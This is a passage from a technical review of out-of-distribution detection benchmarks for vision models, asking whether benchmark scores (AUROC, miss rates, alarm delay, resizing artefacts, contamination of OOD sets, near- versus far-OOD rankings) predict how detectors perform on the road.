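AUTC rewards a wide gap between ID and OOD scores, but as an average it is a poor measure of the rare errors that matter at low false alarm rates. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP has the better AUTC although it misses three times as many images as ODIN at 5% false alarms. Rescaling the scores can also change AUTC without changing which inputs a detector can separate, which makes it awkward for energies and distances that have no natural upper limit. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and leave open whether wider separation leads to more robust detection. Their advice on thresholds is easier to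 accept. They recommend choosing one threshold using ID data or a separate validation set, keeping it for all OOD datasets, and reporting both error rates.

### Alarms that come too late

A fixed threshold also makes it possible to measure delay, which NHTSA asked Tesla about, but this requires a sequence of inputs rather than separate images. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight OOD detectors on a simulated lunar lander steered by a trained policy. The inputs are eight numbers, such as position, speed and tilt. One of nine faults, such as sensor noise or a stuck engine, begins a third of the way through each 500-step flight. Delay is the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm. A flight without an alarm is given a delay of 334 steps, the number remaining when the fault begins.

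| OOD detector | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 (OOD positive) | Mean delay in steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamics model (error in predicting the next state) | 0.874 | 37.8% | 271.9 |
| Time series features (statistics over recent steps) | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74.3% | 108.9 |

The dynamics model had the best AUROC and FPR95 of all eight detectors, but also the longest delay. The same detector ranked first on both AUROC and FPR95 for eight of the nine faults. When the fault was a sudden change in how far the lander moved at each step, the dynamics model had an AUROC of 0.927 and took 297 steps to raise an alarm, while the time series features had an AUROC of 0.899 and took 27 steps.

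Part of this gap comes from the benchmark's thresholds. The dynamics model raises an alarm only above its highest score on held-out normal flights, whereas most of the others use a high percentile. A lower threshold would presumably make it faster but cause more false alarms. The fastest OOD detector had an AUROC of 0.47 on the hardest fault, slightly worse than chance, so its early alarms are poor evidence that it detected the fault.

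Mittag and colleagues also ran a check that image benchmarks could copy, labelling the later part of fault-free flights as anomalous and computing AUROC as usual. One OOD detector reached 0.812 because its scores tend to rise during any flight. When they compared faulty steps only with normal steps from the same point in a flight, the same detector's average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539. AUROC reflects any difference between the two groups of inputs, even one unrelated to the fault.

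These results come from a single simulated lander without camera images, and Mittag and colleagues present them as a demonstration of their framework. They are enough to show that ranking inputs well does not guarantee a timely alarm.

### Three strengths of predictive validity

"The benchmark predicts performance on the road" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The strongest claim is that an OOD detector that misses 5% of anomalies on the benchmark will miss about 5% of those in service at the same threshold. AUROC cannot support this claim because it isn't a miss rate at any threshold. When ID is the positive class, FPR95 is the miss rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. To check whether that rate holds in service, a developer would fix the threshold in advance, record ordinary driving, and have people search the recordings for anomalies without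 seeing the detector's flags. Reviewing only flagged frames would hide the misses. The number of anomalies found limits how precisely the developer can estimate the miss rate.

A weaker claim is that the ranking stays the same, so the OOD detector with the better benchmark score also catches more anomalies on the road, even if both detectors do worse there. To test this, researchers could attach a dozen or more detectors to the same perception model, set them all to the same false alarm rate on normal driving, and compute the rank correlation between their benchmark scores and their detection rates on recorded anomalies. There is already reason to doubt the claim, because ODIN beats SNGP on Tiny ImageNet but loses to it on house numbers, and Zhang and colleagues found no method that was consistently best across their datasets. If the ranking changes between benchmark datasets, at least some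 of those rankings must differ from the ranking on any given road. Benchmark scores and road detection rates could still be moderately correlated across many detectors.

The weakest claim is that passing the benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for an OOD detector to be usable in a vehicle. Testing this requires running the detectors that failed the benchmark on the road recordings too. If even one of them catches operational anomalies at a tolerable false alarm rate, the claim is false for that benchmark and pass mark.

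If AUROC is the pass mark, a useful detector can fail. Suppose an OOD detector scores 30% of anomalies above every normal frame and cannot tell the rest from normal frames. Its AUROC is 0.65, which would look like a failure next to B's 0.9. Yet with its threshold set just above the highest-scoring normal frame, it could warn of 30% of anomalies with no false alarms, while at least 1,999 of every 2,000 flags from B would be false.

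## Low-level image statistics in far-OOD tests

Premise 1 of the inference from benchmark to road is that an OOD detector's scores reflect recognition of something new. If the ID and OOD images were downsized with different software, the scores may instead reflect differences in the software. The premise is doubtful at best for some widely used far-OOD sets.

### Differences that have nothing to do with objects

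The steps in making a digital image leave traces in its pixels. Sensors add noise that varies with the camera and the light. JPEG compression encodes a picture in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and can leave faint edges where the blocks meet. Some datasets, such as MNIST with its grey digits on black, use only part of the colour range.

Simple statistics can pick up such traces without recognising what an image shows. *On the detection of anomalous or out-of-distribution data in vision models* (O'Mahony, O'Sullivan and Nikolov, 2024) splits each image into 8 × 8 blocks, converts the blocks into frequencies, and counts the first digits of the resulting numbers. In natural photographs these digits roughly follow Benford's law, under which 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common. Blur, reduced contrast and fog increased the typical deviation from this law in ImageNet photographs, but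 mild noise did not. O'Mahony and colleagues expect their method to detect changes in the look of an image, but not new classes.

Resizing is a particular problem for CIFAR benchmarks. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, so researchers have to shrink most other photographs to match. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one pixel from each block of the original, while other methods average over neighbouring pixels. Suppose each pixel in a photograph of gravel has a brightness of either 50 or 150 at random, and a researcher shrinks the photograph by a factor of eight in each direction. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one pixel in 64, and the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels remains 5,000. Averaging each block gives values close to 100, with an average squared difference of about 78. The differences between neighbouring pixels are therefore enough to tell the two versions apart,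 even though both show the same gravel.

### A baseline built on pixel values

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, tested how well low-level image statistics detect out-of-distribution images on the benchmarks of the time. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixel values of CIFAR-10, channel by channel, and flagged images that were improbable under it. Because it models only single pixel values, the mixture has no representation of edges, shapes or objects. They measured average precision, an estimate of AUPR.

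| Anomalies, with CIFAR-10 as ID | Average precision |
| --- | --- |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes), resized | 99.77% |
| iSUN (also scenes) | 99.21% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 99.03% |
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 96.84% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.06% |
| one CIFAR-10 class held out, mean of ten runs | 11.17% |

The chance level differs between these rows because a random score has an average precision equal to the share of anomalies in the test. In the last row, one class in ten is anomalous, so chance is 10% and the mixture scores barely above it. In the other rows, chance would be 50% with equal numbers of ID and OOD images.

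The hold-out test is hard, but an OOD detector can do better than chance on it. The softmax confidence of a classifier trained on the other nine classes scored 34.9% on average, where chance is 10%, and ranged from 14% for automobiles to 49% for deer. The classifier therefore uses information that the mixture lacks, though not always enough to detect the unseen class well. In a similar test with ten kinds of car from ImageNet, also with chance at 10%, softmax confidence scored only 11.1% when ambulances were held out.

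Cropped LSUN is an exception among the scene sets, although its content differs just as much from CIFAR-10's. Ahmed and Courville found that most of its images are patches of nearly uniform colour and texture. Their pixel values fall well within CIFAR-10's range, so they are probable under the mixture. The amount of edges in an image, another trivial feature, separated the two datasets with an average precision of about 87.5%.

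These baselines show that a neural OOD detector could rely on pixel statistics, though they do not prove that it does. A score of 99% on resized LSUN is therefore no evidence that the detector recognised a scene as new.

### The smoothness score

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, looked at the resized LSUN and ImageNet images themselves and found artificial noise from a faulty resizing procedure. To measure its effect, they summed the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, as in the gravel example, and used the distance from the training average as an OOD score:

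$$\text{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}} (x_i - x_j)^2, \qquad S_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \left|\text{TV}(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{TV}(x_m)\right|$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_M$ are the training images. Tack and colleagues then rebuilt both sets with a correct resizing operation. They drew 1,000 images from each of ten LSUN classes and 10,000 images from ImageNet, leaving out ImageNet classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, such as airliner and ambulance.

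The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset. CSI, the paper's own method, trains a network to tell each image apart from other images and from rotated copies of itself.

| Score | LSUN, old | LSUN, repaired | ImageNet, old | ImageNet, repaired | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoothness | 95.7% | 44.1% | 90.5% | 52.8% | 52.1% |
| Softmax confidence | 90.7% | 87.5% | 88.3% | 87.4% | 85.8% |
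| Rotation prediction | 89.2% | 77.7% | 90.5% | 83.2% | 79.0% |
| CSI | 97.5% | 90.3% | 97.6% | 93.3% | 89.2% |

A sum of pixel differences detected out-of-distribution images better than a trained classifier's confidence did on the old test sets, but no better than chance on the repaired ones. The neural methods lost between 1 and 12 points on the repaired sets, so most of their performance must have come from something other than image smoothness.

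The repaired sets also contain different photographs from the old ones, so the drops combine the effect of resizing with that of new content.

### The same photographs, resized four ways

A later experiment in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (Anirudh and Thiagarajan, 2022) removed this confound by shrinking 10,000 LSUN test images with four methods from one software library and running the same OOD detectors on each version. The table gives miss rates with the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The Gram-matrix score compares correlations among the network's features with those seen in training. AMP, the paper's proposed method, measures how much a prediction changes when the network receives the image relative to different training images.

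| OOD detector | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gram matrices | 1.8% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 46.3% |
| AMP | 7.1% | 13.0% | 13.9% | 14.3% |
| Energy | 28.6% | 34.5% | 33.0% | 32.0% |
| Softmax confidence | 41.5% | 47.8% | 45.5% | 45.3% |

The Gram-matrix score missed almost none of the photographs when they were resized with the nearest-neighbour method, but nearly half of them with any other method. Only the resizing changed, so image content cannot explain the difference. The other three detectors' results changed much less on CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the energy score was also sensitive to resizing, and its miss rate rose from 52% to between 81% and 85%.

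The artefacts also changed the ranking. The Gram-matrix score ranked first of the four with nearest-neighbour resizing but last with bicubic. In the comparison by Tack and colleagues, CSI stayed first after the repair, but softmax confidence overtook rotation prediction on ImageNet. A developer choosing an OOD detector from a table of results on resized LSUN therefore could not tell from the table alone whether the ranking was sound or determined by the resizing software.

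Such sets have influenced well-known averages. Liu and colleagues found that softmax confidence missed 51% of OOD images and the energy score missed 33%, averaged over six datasets that include iSUN and both versions of LSUN. Anirudh and Thiagarajan report the results for each dataset. Without those three, the averages are 56% and 43%. The energy score still does better, but its lead shrinks from 18 points to 13.

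### Why simple images look familiar to generative models

Research on generative models also raised questions about image statistics. These models learn a probability distribution over images, so the obvious OOD score is how improbable an image is under it. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this score with Glow, a model that can compute an image's probability density exactly. The paper reported likelihoods in bits per dimension, the average code length for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

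After training on CIFAR-10, Glow needed 3.464 bits per dimension to encode new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.389 for images of house numbers, which it had never seen. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, and the difference is about 3,300 bits over a whole image. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood. In a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues trace the gap to the mean and variance of the data and the curvature of the model. Images of house numbers have less varied pixel values than CIFAR-10 images, much like the uniform patches in cropped LSUN.

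A biased coin shows how an unfamiliar input can have a higher likelihood than every familiar one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. That sequence is $2^{234}$ times as probable as any one sequence with 600 heads, yet practically every real sequence has around 600 heads because there are so many such sequences. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) explains high likelihoods for unfamiliar inputs along these lines and proposes testing whether inputs have a typical likelihood instead of a high one.

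Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, identified complexity as the image property involved. Among their datasets, Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave the highest likelihood to images of a single flat colour and the lowest to random noise. When they simplified the noise by averaging over increasingly large squares, the likelihood rose at every step. They measured complexity by the size of the losslessly compressed file, such as a PNG. Across datasets, the correlation between this size and the likelihood was stronger than −0.9. They concluded that file size alone would detect OOD images about as well as the likelihood does.

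Their remedy subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$ from the model's own code length, both in bits per dimension:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

Serrà and colleagues' score is high when a general-purpose compressor encodes an image more efficiently, relative to the trained model, than it does the training data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the score raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 for house numbers and from 0.609 to 0.931 for traffic signs, but reached only 0.736 for CIFAR-100. Correcting for complexity helped most where complexity had been the main difference. Because the ID side consisted of training images, even unseen CIFAR-10 test images had an AUROC of 0.618. Part of the CIFAR-100 result may therefore reflect the images being new to the model rather than their content.

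*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that image complexity also strongly affects likelihoods from diffusion models, a newer type of generative model that produces images by removing noise in steps.

Compressed size can differ even between two versions of the same dataset. In *MOOD*, Lin, Dutta Roy and Li (2021) ranked ten common OOD sets by compressed size. Cropped LSUN was the fourth simplest and resized LSUN the most complex, although both come from the same collection of photographs.

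Lin and colleagues also used compressed size to choose how many network layers each image passed through, sending simple images to a classifier after the early layers. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the average AUROC was 0.913, against 0.905 for the energy score at the last layer. Early layers mostly respond to colours, edges and textures, so stopping there should have made detection worse if detecting the simpler OOD sets required recognising objects.

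### What the repairs fixed

Defenders of dataset pairs can reply that the field has fixed the worst of these problems. The repaired LSUN and ImageNet sets have been available since 2020. SCOOD, a benchmark from 2021, removed resizing artefacts and reclassified images of known classes, such as cats from Tiny ImageNet, as ID. OpenOOD 1.5 dropped two sets because of artefacts, and its CIFAR tests use neither LSUN nor iSUN. The reply is strongest for near-OOD tests, because smoothness has an AUROC of only 52% on CIFAR-100, where CSI reaches 89%.

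OpenOOD's far-OOD tests are weaker. They still include MNIST and house numbers as tests for CIFAR models. Digits on a plain background really are simpler than photographs, so the difference is not a software artefact. The smoothness score has an AUROC of 0.86 on house numbers. On MNIST, Glow's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.001, so an OOD detector that flagged images with a *high* likelihood would have scored 0.999. File size would presumably do almost as well. A detector can therefore get a near-perfect result on MNIST without recognising anything in the images.

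The experiments on resizing and smoothness used 32 × 32 pixel images, so they are weak evidence about OpenOOD's ImageNet tests, which use larger photographs. Researchers could check those tests with little effort by reporting the AUROCs of smoothness and file size beside their own method's. An untrained network would be another useful baseline.

Researchers also kept using the older sets after the repairs. Anirudh and Thiagarajan demonstrated the resizing problem in 2022, but their main comparison in the same paper still included iSUN and both versions of LSUN. Park and colleagues used OpenOOD in 2026, but it is uncertain how many other papers from 2025 and 2026 still report the older sets. An average over "six OOD datasets" may include them, so it is worth checking which datasets were used before comparing it with other results.

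### Camera and source as a shortcut on the road

Driving data can contain the same kind of shortcut. ID frames often come from one fleet with one camera model and processing pipeline. Mattresses on motorways are rare in such recordings, so a benchmark designer may take images of them from the web or another vehicle. Every anomalous image then differs from the normal frames in lens, noise, compression and resizing as well as content.

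Two extreme OOD detectors, one that responds only to the camera and one that responds only to unfamiliar objects, show how this affects the results. The table gives their AUROC against ordinary frames from the vehicle's own camera.

| Images on the OOD side | Responds to camera | Responds to objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| anomalies from the web | 100% | 100% |
| ordinary roads from the web | 100% | 50% |
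| anomalies from the vehicle's own camera | 50% | 100% |

The usual test, in the first row, cannot tell them apart. The control in the second row is easy to run because it needs no anomalies, only ordinary road scenes from the same source as the anomalies. Mittag and colleagues used the same principle in their lunar lander check, which compared faulty and normal steps from the same point in a flight.

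None of the experiments on pixel statistics in this section used road recordings as ID data, so they do not show how large the effect is in driving. It probably depends on whether the benchmark scores pixels or whole frames. If the OOD detector scores each pixel and the test compares an object such as a mattress with the road around it in the same frame, both carry traces of the same camera, which removes most of the shortcut of telling them apart by camera. Tests that score whole frames lack this protection, and pixel-level tests can lose it if the designer pastes the object in from another photograph.

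An OOD detector that relies on camera characteristics misses a mattress on the road if the camera is the usual one, and it may flag every frame after a workshop fits a different camera or an update changes the image compression. Ahmed and Courville argue that a model should tolerate such differences and that only changes in content relevant to its task should count as anomalies. Likelihood scores could also fail in fog. Fog removes detail and makes an image simpler, so a generative model might assign a higher likelihood to a foggy road than to a clear one.

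Ahmed and Courville recommend taking normal and anomalous images from one source by holding out classes, but they warn that this does not remove every shortcut. In ImageNet, race cars usually appear on race tracks, and ringneck snakes are so small that people tend to photograph them in their hands, so an OOD detector can respond to the track or the hand. Road anomalies recorded by the fleet's own cameras could have similar regularities, for instance if most recordings of fallen cargo come from vehicles that had already slowed down in a queue. Ahmed and Courville therefore advise holding out each class in turn, so that no single regularity of this kind decides the result.

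## From far-OOD results to near-OOD results

Premise 2 of the inference from benchmark results to road performance is that far-OOD results also hold for near-OOD data. This premise matters for objects like the mattress, which is closer to near-OOD than to far-OOD data.

In its strong form, the premise is that an OOD detector that catches nearly all far-OOD images also catches most near-OOD images. In its weak form, it is that the detector that does best on far-OOD data also does best on near-OOD data, even if it catches fewer near-OOD images.

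### One OOD detector on both kinds of data

Recent results contradict the strong form. Their source is InterNeg, an OOD detector that Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, built on CLIP. CLIP is a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, and it places an image close to texts that describe it. InterNeg compares each image with the names of the ID classes and with 2,000 "negative" words that fit the ID images poorly. If $h$ is the image's feature vector, $e_i$ the vector of the $i$-th class name and $e_j^-$ that of the $j$-th negative word, the basic score is

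$$S_{\text{neg}}(x) = \frac{\sum_j e^{\cos(h,\, e_j^-)/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{\cos(h,\, e_i)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\cos(h,\, e_j^-)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature parameter. The score is high when the negative words match the image better than the class names do.

Xu and colleagues treat ID as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the miss rate at 5% false alarms.

| ID dataset | OOD dataset | Group | Miss rate | AUROC |
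| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard | near | 70.0% | 80.2% |
| | NINCO | near | 60.9% | 84.2% |
| | OpenImage-O | far | 32.3% | 93.7% |
| | Textures | far | 18.2% | 96.7% |
| | iNaturalist (plants) | far | 0.4% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | near | 65.0% | 86.7% |
| | CIFAR-10 | near | 60.1% | 84.2% |
| | Places365 | far | 55.7% | 89.4% |
| | Textures | far | 21.2% | 96.8% |
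| | House numbers | far | 3.2% | 99.4% |
| | MNIST | far | 0.01% | 99.97% |

With ImageNet-1K as ID, InterNeg misses 1 in 250 plant images but 3 in 5 NINCO images. The near-zero miss rate on MNIST comes from models with CIFAR classes as ID, so it should be compared with the 60% to 65% miss rates on CIFAR-100's near-OOD sets. A 5% false alarm rate is already far too high for a vehicle, and adjusting the threshold to lower it can only raise these miss rates.

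Results also vary widely across far-OOD sets. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set, InterNeg's miss rate averages 20% across the far-OOD sets but reaches 56% on Places365, nearly its miss rate on CIFAR-10, a near-OOD set. The far-OOD category is too broad for its average to predict the miss rate on another far-OOD set, let alone a near-OOD one.

Part of InterNeg's success depends on how benchmarks present OOD data. During testing, it converts images it classifies as OOD with high confidence into additional negative texts, which can help it detect later images of the same kind. This step reduced the average miss rate across iNaturalist, Textures and two sets of scenes from 24% to 14%. A vehicle may encounter only one mattress, so it may not get the repeated examples that a benchmark with thousands of plant images can provide. However, Xu and colleagues also tested mixtures with as few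 as one OOD image per 1,000 ID images, and InterNeg still outperformed its closest competitor.

### Whether the best far-OOD detector is also the best near-OOD detector

The weak form concerns rankings. The table below gives Spearman rank correlations calculated from reported average near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The first three rows use AUROCs from Xu and colleagues, and the three medical rows use AUROCs from *OpenMIBOOD*.

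| ID dataset | Methods | Best on far-OOD | Best on near-OOD | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-1K | 10 | InterNeg | LAPT | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | InterNeg | outlier exposure | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | InterNeg | InterNeg | 0.71 |
| MIDOG (tumour cells) | 24 | multi-layer Mahalanobis | multi-layer Mahalanobis | 0.96 |
| PhaKIR (gallbladder surgery) | 24 | multi-layer Mahalanobis | multi-layer Mahalanobis | 0.18 |
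| OASIS-3 (brain scans) | 24 | multi-layer Mahalanobis, tied with four others | multi-layer Mahalanobis | 0.91 |

The best far-OOD method usually does well on near-OOD data too. On near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, LAPT, which tunes CLIP's text prompts, leads InterNeg by only 0.4 points, about as much as InterNeg's result varies with the order of the test images.

CIFAR-100 is the clear exception. Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about a set of extra images, has the best near-OOD AUROC there, at 88.3%. But its far-OOD AUROC is 81.4%, 15 points below InterNeg's, so a developer who chose by far-OOD results would have rejected it.

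These correlations are very uncertain because each is based on only seven to ten methods. On ImageNet-1K, one method comes last on both near-OOD and far-OOD data, and leaving it out lowers the correlation from 0.48 to 0.28. The comparison also mixes CLIP-based methods with conventional classifiers. The four methods that use CLIP without further training rank in the same order on near-OOD and far-OOD data, so rankings may carry over better when the methods are similar.

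Whether a far-OOD ranking holds on near-OOD data can also depend on the metric. On far-OOD data for both CIFAR datasets, InterNeg beats AdaNeg, another CLIP-based method, in both AUROC and miss rate. On near-OOD data, InterNeg still has the higher AUROC, but AdaNeg has the lower miss rate (20% against 24% on CIFAR-10, and 59% against 63% on CIFAR-100).

On PhaKIR, some methods ranked very differently on far-OOD and near-OOD data. ODIN came second of 24 on far-OOD data with an AUROC of 71.8%, but 19th on near-OOD data with 41.8%, which is worse than chance. ViM, which combines features and logits, came second on near-OOD data with 81.1% but reached only 55.3% on far-OOD data. *OpenMIBOOD* tuned the methods' settings on near-OOD validation images, which may have lowered some far-OOD results.

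Nineteen of the 24 methods did worse on PhaKIR's far-OOD data than on its near-OOD data, so images whose content differs more from the training data are not always easier to detect. The surgical-instrument classifier behind these scores has a class called "No-Instrument". For images of bowel polyps, it gave that class higher scores than ID images received. A mattress on the road could similarly get a high score for a broad class such as "road surface".

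The multi-layer Mahalanobis score performed best on all three medical datasets, but probably not because it is best at recognising new content. *OpenMIBOOD* attributes much of the score's success to early network layers, which respond to edges and colours. On MIDOG, the score almost perfectly separated one group of near-OOD cells that differed in species, scanner and institution as well as cell type. It did much worse on cells of another type from the same species, scanner and institution. High correlations on MIDOG could therefore arise because its near-OOD and far-OOD sets share differences in appearance. A mattress seen through the usual camera would have few of these differences.

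Rankings also change between fields. On ImageNet-1K, ASH and SCALE, which modify a network's activations before scoring, lead the conventional image-based methods in Xu and colleagues' near-OOD comparison. Across the three medical benchmarks, they rank twelfth and tenth of 24 on near-OOD data. Feature-based scores tended to do better on medical images, and logit-based scores on natural photographs. *OpenMIBOOD* suggests that the lower variance of medical images and their small number of classes may explain this, but leaves the cause open. It is unclear which ranking would apply to road images, since they don't closely resemble either medical images or the natural photographs in ImageNet-1K.

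### How much depends on the network

*One Model, Many Behaviors* compares 21 OOD detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, each trained on ImageNet in a different way. Besides near-OOD and far-OOD data, it includes "extreme" data (MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures) and "synthetic" data (artificial images). An analysis of variance divides the differences in AUROC among their possible sources.

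| Source of variation | Share |
| --- | --- |
| OOD category | 34% |
| Combination of network and OOD detector | 21% |
| Network | 10% |
| OOD detector | 7% |
| Combination of OOD detector and OOD category | 5% |

The remaining share comes from other combinations and unexplained variation. Without near-OOD data, the OOD category's share falls to about 7%, so most of the category's effect comes from the difference between near-OOD data and the rest.

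The last two rows matter most for the weak form of premise 2. Overall differences between detectors explain 7% of the variation, and how those differences change with the kind of OOD data explains almost as much. The pairing of detector and network explains even more. A detector ranking from a public ResNet-50 may therefore not hold on a vehicle's own network, even for the same OOD data.

OOD detection can also get worse when the classifier gets more accurate. A newer training recipe in this comparison raised classification accuracy from 76.2% to 80.9% but lowered the average AUROC over all detectors and datasets from 89.1% to 74.3%. By contrast, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, found that standard cross-entropy training gave the most consistent results on both near-OOD and far-OOD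 data. They used a smaller network and compared only four training objectives, each with its own scoring rule.

### Groups defined by difficulty

OpenOOD sorts its ImageNet OOD datasets into near and far by difficulty, so the near-OOD scores are lower by definition. The gap shows that performance varies between datasets, but not that semantic closeness caused the difference.

The same circularity can affect explanations of why a detector works. Park and colleagues measured how sharply a network's loss curves as its parameters change, and reported that this curvature rises with the severity of the shift. One of their measures, the Hessian trace, rises 32% from near-OOD to far-OOD data on ImageNet-1K (46,543 to 61,296), but only 2% on CIFAR-100 (25,447 to 26,034), where the near and far groups depend on content. The ImageNet increase may partly reflect the selection of far-OOD sets that were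 already easy to detect.

This doesn't refute their finding. Their other measure, the largest eigenvalue, more than triples from near-OOD to far-OOD data on CIFAR-100. The circularity also affects comparisons of rankings less, because sorting datasets by overall difficulty does not determine which detector does best on each.

### Known objects in OOD images

A low near-OOD score can also reflect errors in the test data. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, count an image as OOD only if it shows no object from an ID class, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K and found that many break this rule. They call this contamination and distinguish two forms:

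- *Categorical contamination* affects whole classes. Places includes hayfields, although "hay" is an ImageNet class.
- *Incidental contamination* affects single images, such as a picture labelled "sky" that also shows a plane.

The first column of figures below comes from this audit. The other two show the best results an ideal OOD detector could get if it separated all genuinely new images from ID images and treated contaminated images like any other ID images. It would accept 95% of the contaminated images, which the benchmark would count as misses.

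| OOD dataset | Images with ID objects | Ideal detector's miss rate | Ideal detector's AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 0.70 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% | 0.79 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 0.87 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% | 0.98 |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 2.4% | 0.99 |

When in-distribution objects contaminate an OOD test set, the benchmark penalises models for recognising them. One image shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ImageNet class. A strong vision transformer confidently recognised the pole, so the benchmark counted a miss. A weaker ResNet-50 did not recognise the pole and gave a low confidence, so the benchmark credited it with detecting an OOD image, even though overlooking a pole is the more dangerous mistake for a vehicle.

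Removing the contaminated images lowered the measured miss rates and changed the gaps between methods. On Species, a collection of plants, animals and fungi, the miss rate fell by 25.6% for softmax confidence and 33.2% for the Mahalanobis score. Bitterwolf and colleagues also report that over 85% of the images a strong detector supposedly missed on this dataset contained ID objects.

Some detectors score better than the ideal detector in the table, which is only possible if they flag images of ID objects. InterNeg has an AUROC of 0.967 on Textures. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that about 20% of Textures images, such as close-ups of zebra stripes, still show ID objects after the removal of four overlapping classes. If InterNeg ranked the other 80% perfectly, it would still have to rank these contaminated images as more unfamiliar than ordinary ImageNet images about 84% of the time, since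 $(0.967 - 0.8)/0.2 \approx 0.84$. By the audit's definition, flagging these unusual pictures of ID objects is an error, but it raises a detector's score on Textures.

To avoid these problems, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which contains 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves and removed any that showed or might have shown an ID object. To help them remember the 1,000 class names, they displayed a model's five most likely ID classes beside each image. InterNeg's 61% miss rate on NINCO is therefore much better evidence of a near-OOD problem than its 70% miss rate on SSB-hard, where contamination accounts for an unknown part of the misses.

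The 61% is not a general rate for unfamiliar objects, because Bitterwolf and colleagues chose NINCO's classes to be challenging, and most come from plant and animal photographs. They also point out that nobody can draw a random sample of the concepts that might appear in a model's inputs.

Their definition also does not suit road scenes. A frame with a mattress in the lane usually shows asphalt, lane markings and other cars, so a strict audit would remove it as in-distribution. The definition works for pictures with one main subject, but a driving benchmark has to label objects or regions, rather than whole frames, as known or unknown.

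### A trained class labelled as OOD

An error in building the benchmark can push a detector's score below chance. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested an OOD detector on scanned documents, with memos as the OOD class, and obtained an AUROC of 0.326. But the network's training data and the detector's reference data both contained memos, so the detector scored memos as more familiar than new documents from the ID classes. This was correct given its data, but the benchmark counted it as failure.

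Balachandran then deleted the memos from the training data and retrained the network. With memos still as the OOD class, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Balachandran also ran a separate check without retraining, using advertisements as the OOD class instead of memos. The network had never seen advertisements, and the AUROC rose to 0.936.

| OOD detector | Memos in the training data | Memos removed, network retrained |
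| --- | --- | --- |
| Response to disabled attention heads | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.634 | 0.924 |

All three scores recovered after the correction, so the fault was in the benchmark, not in any one method. The detector in the first row, which measures how the network reacts when parts of it are switched off, scored lowest of the three both before and after the correction.

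Balachandran proposes a test for such leaks that requires no retraining. A linear classifier learns from labeled examples to separate the supposed OOD class from the ID data. If it separates them almost perfectly while every ordinary OOD detector stays below an AUROC of 0.65, a trained class has probably leaked into the OOD data. In a controlled trial, the test identified 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases.

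The check flagged only one of 24 standard near-OOD and far-OOD pairs, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran considers difficult but free of leaks. Leaks therefore do not explain the usual gap between far-OOD and near-OOD results. They are a greater risk when a researcher creates an "unknown" class from a single driving dataset, for example by declaring trailers OOD while the training recordings still contain them. Benchmarks for object detectors can have a related overlap between known and unknown objects.

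### Whether a classifier can know what is new

Li and colleagues argue that detectors, including feature-based ones, fail on near-OOD inputs because of how they work, and that better scoring rules cannot fully fix this.

The argument begins with the claim that a classifier learns only the features it needs to separate its own classes. In the experiment with airplanes, cats and trucks, the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. This result is convincing for that network, but separating three classes requires very few features. In the hold-out experiments by Ahmed and Courville, a classifier trained on nine CIFAR-10 classes did clearly better than chance at detecting the tenth, but was far from reliable.

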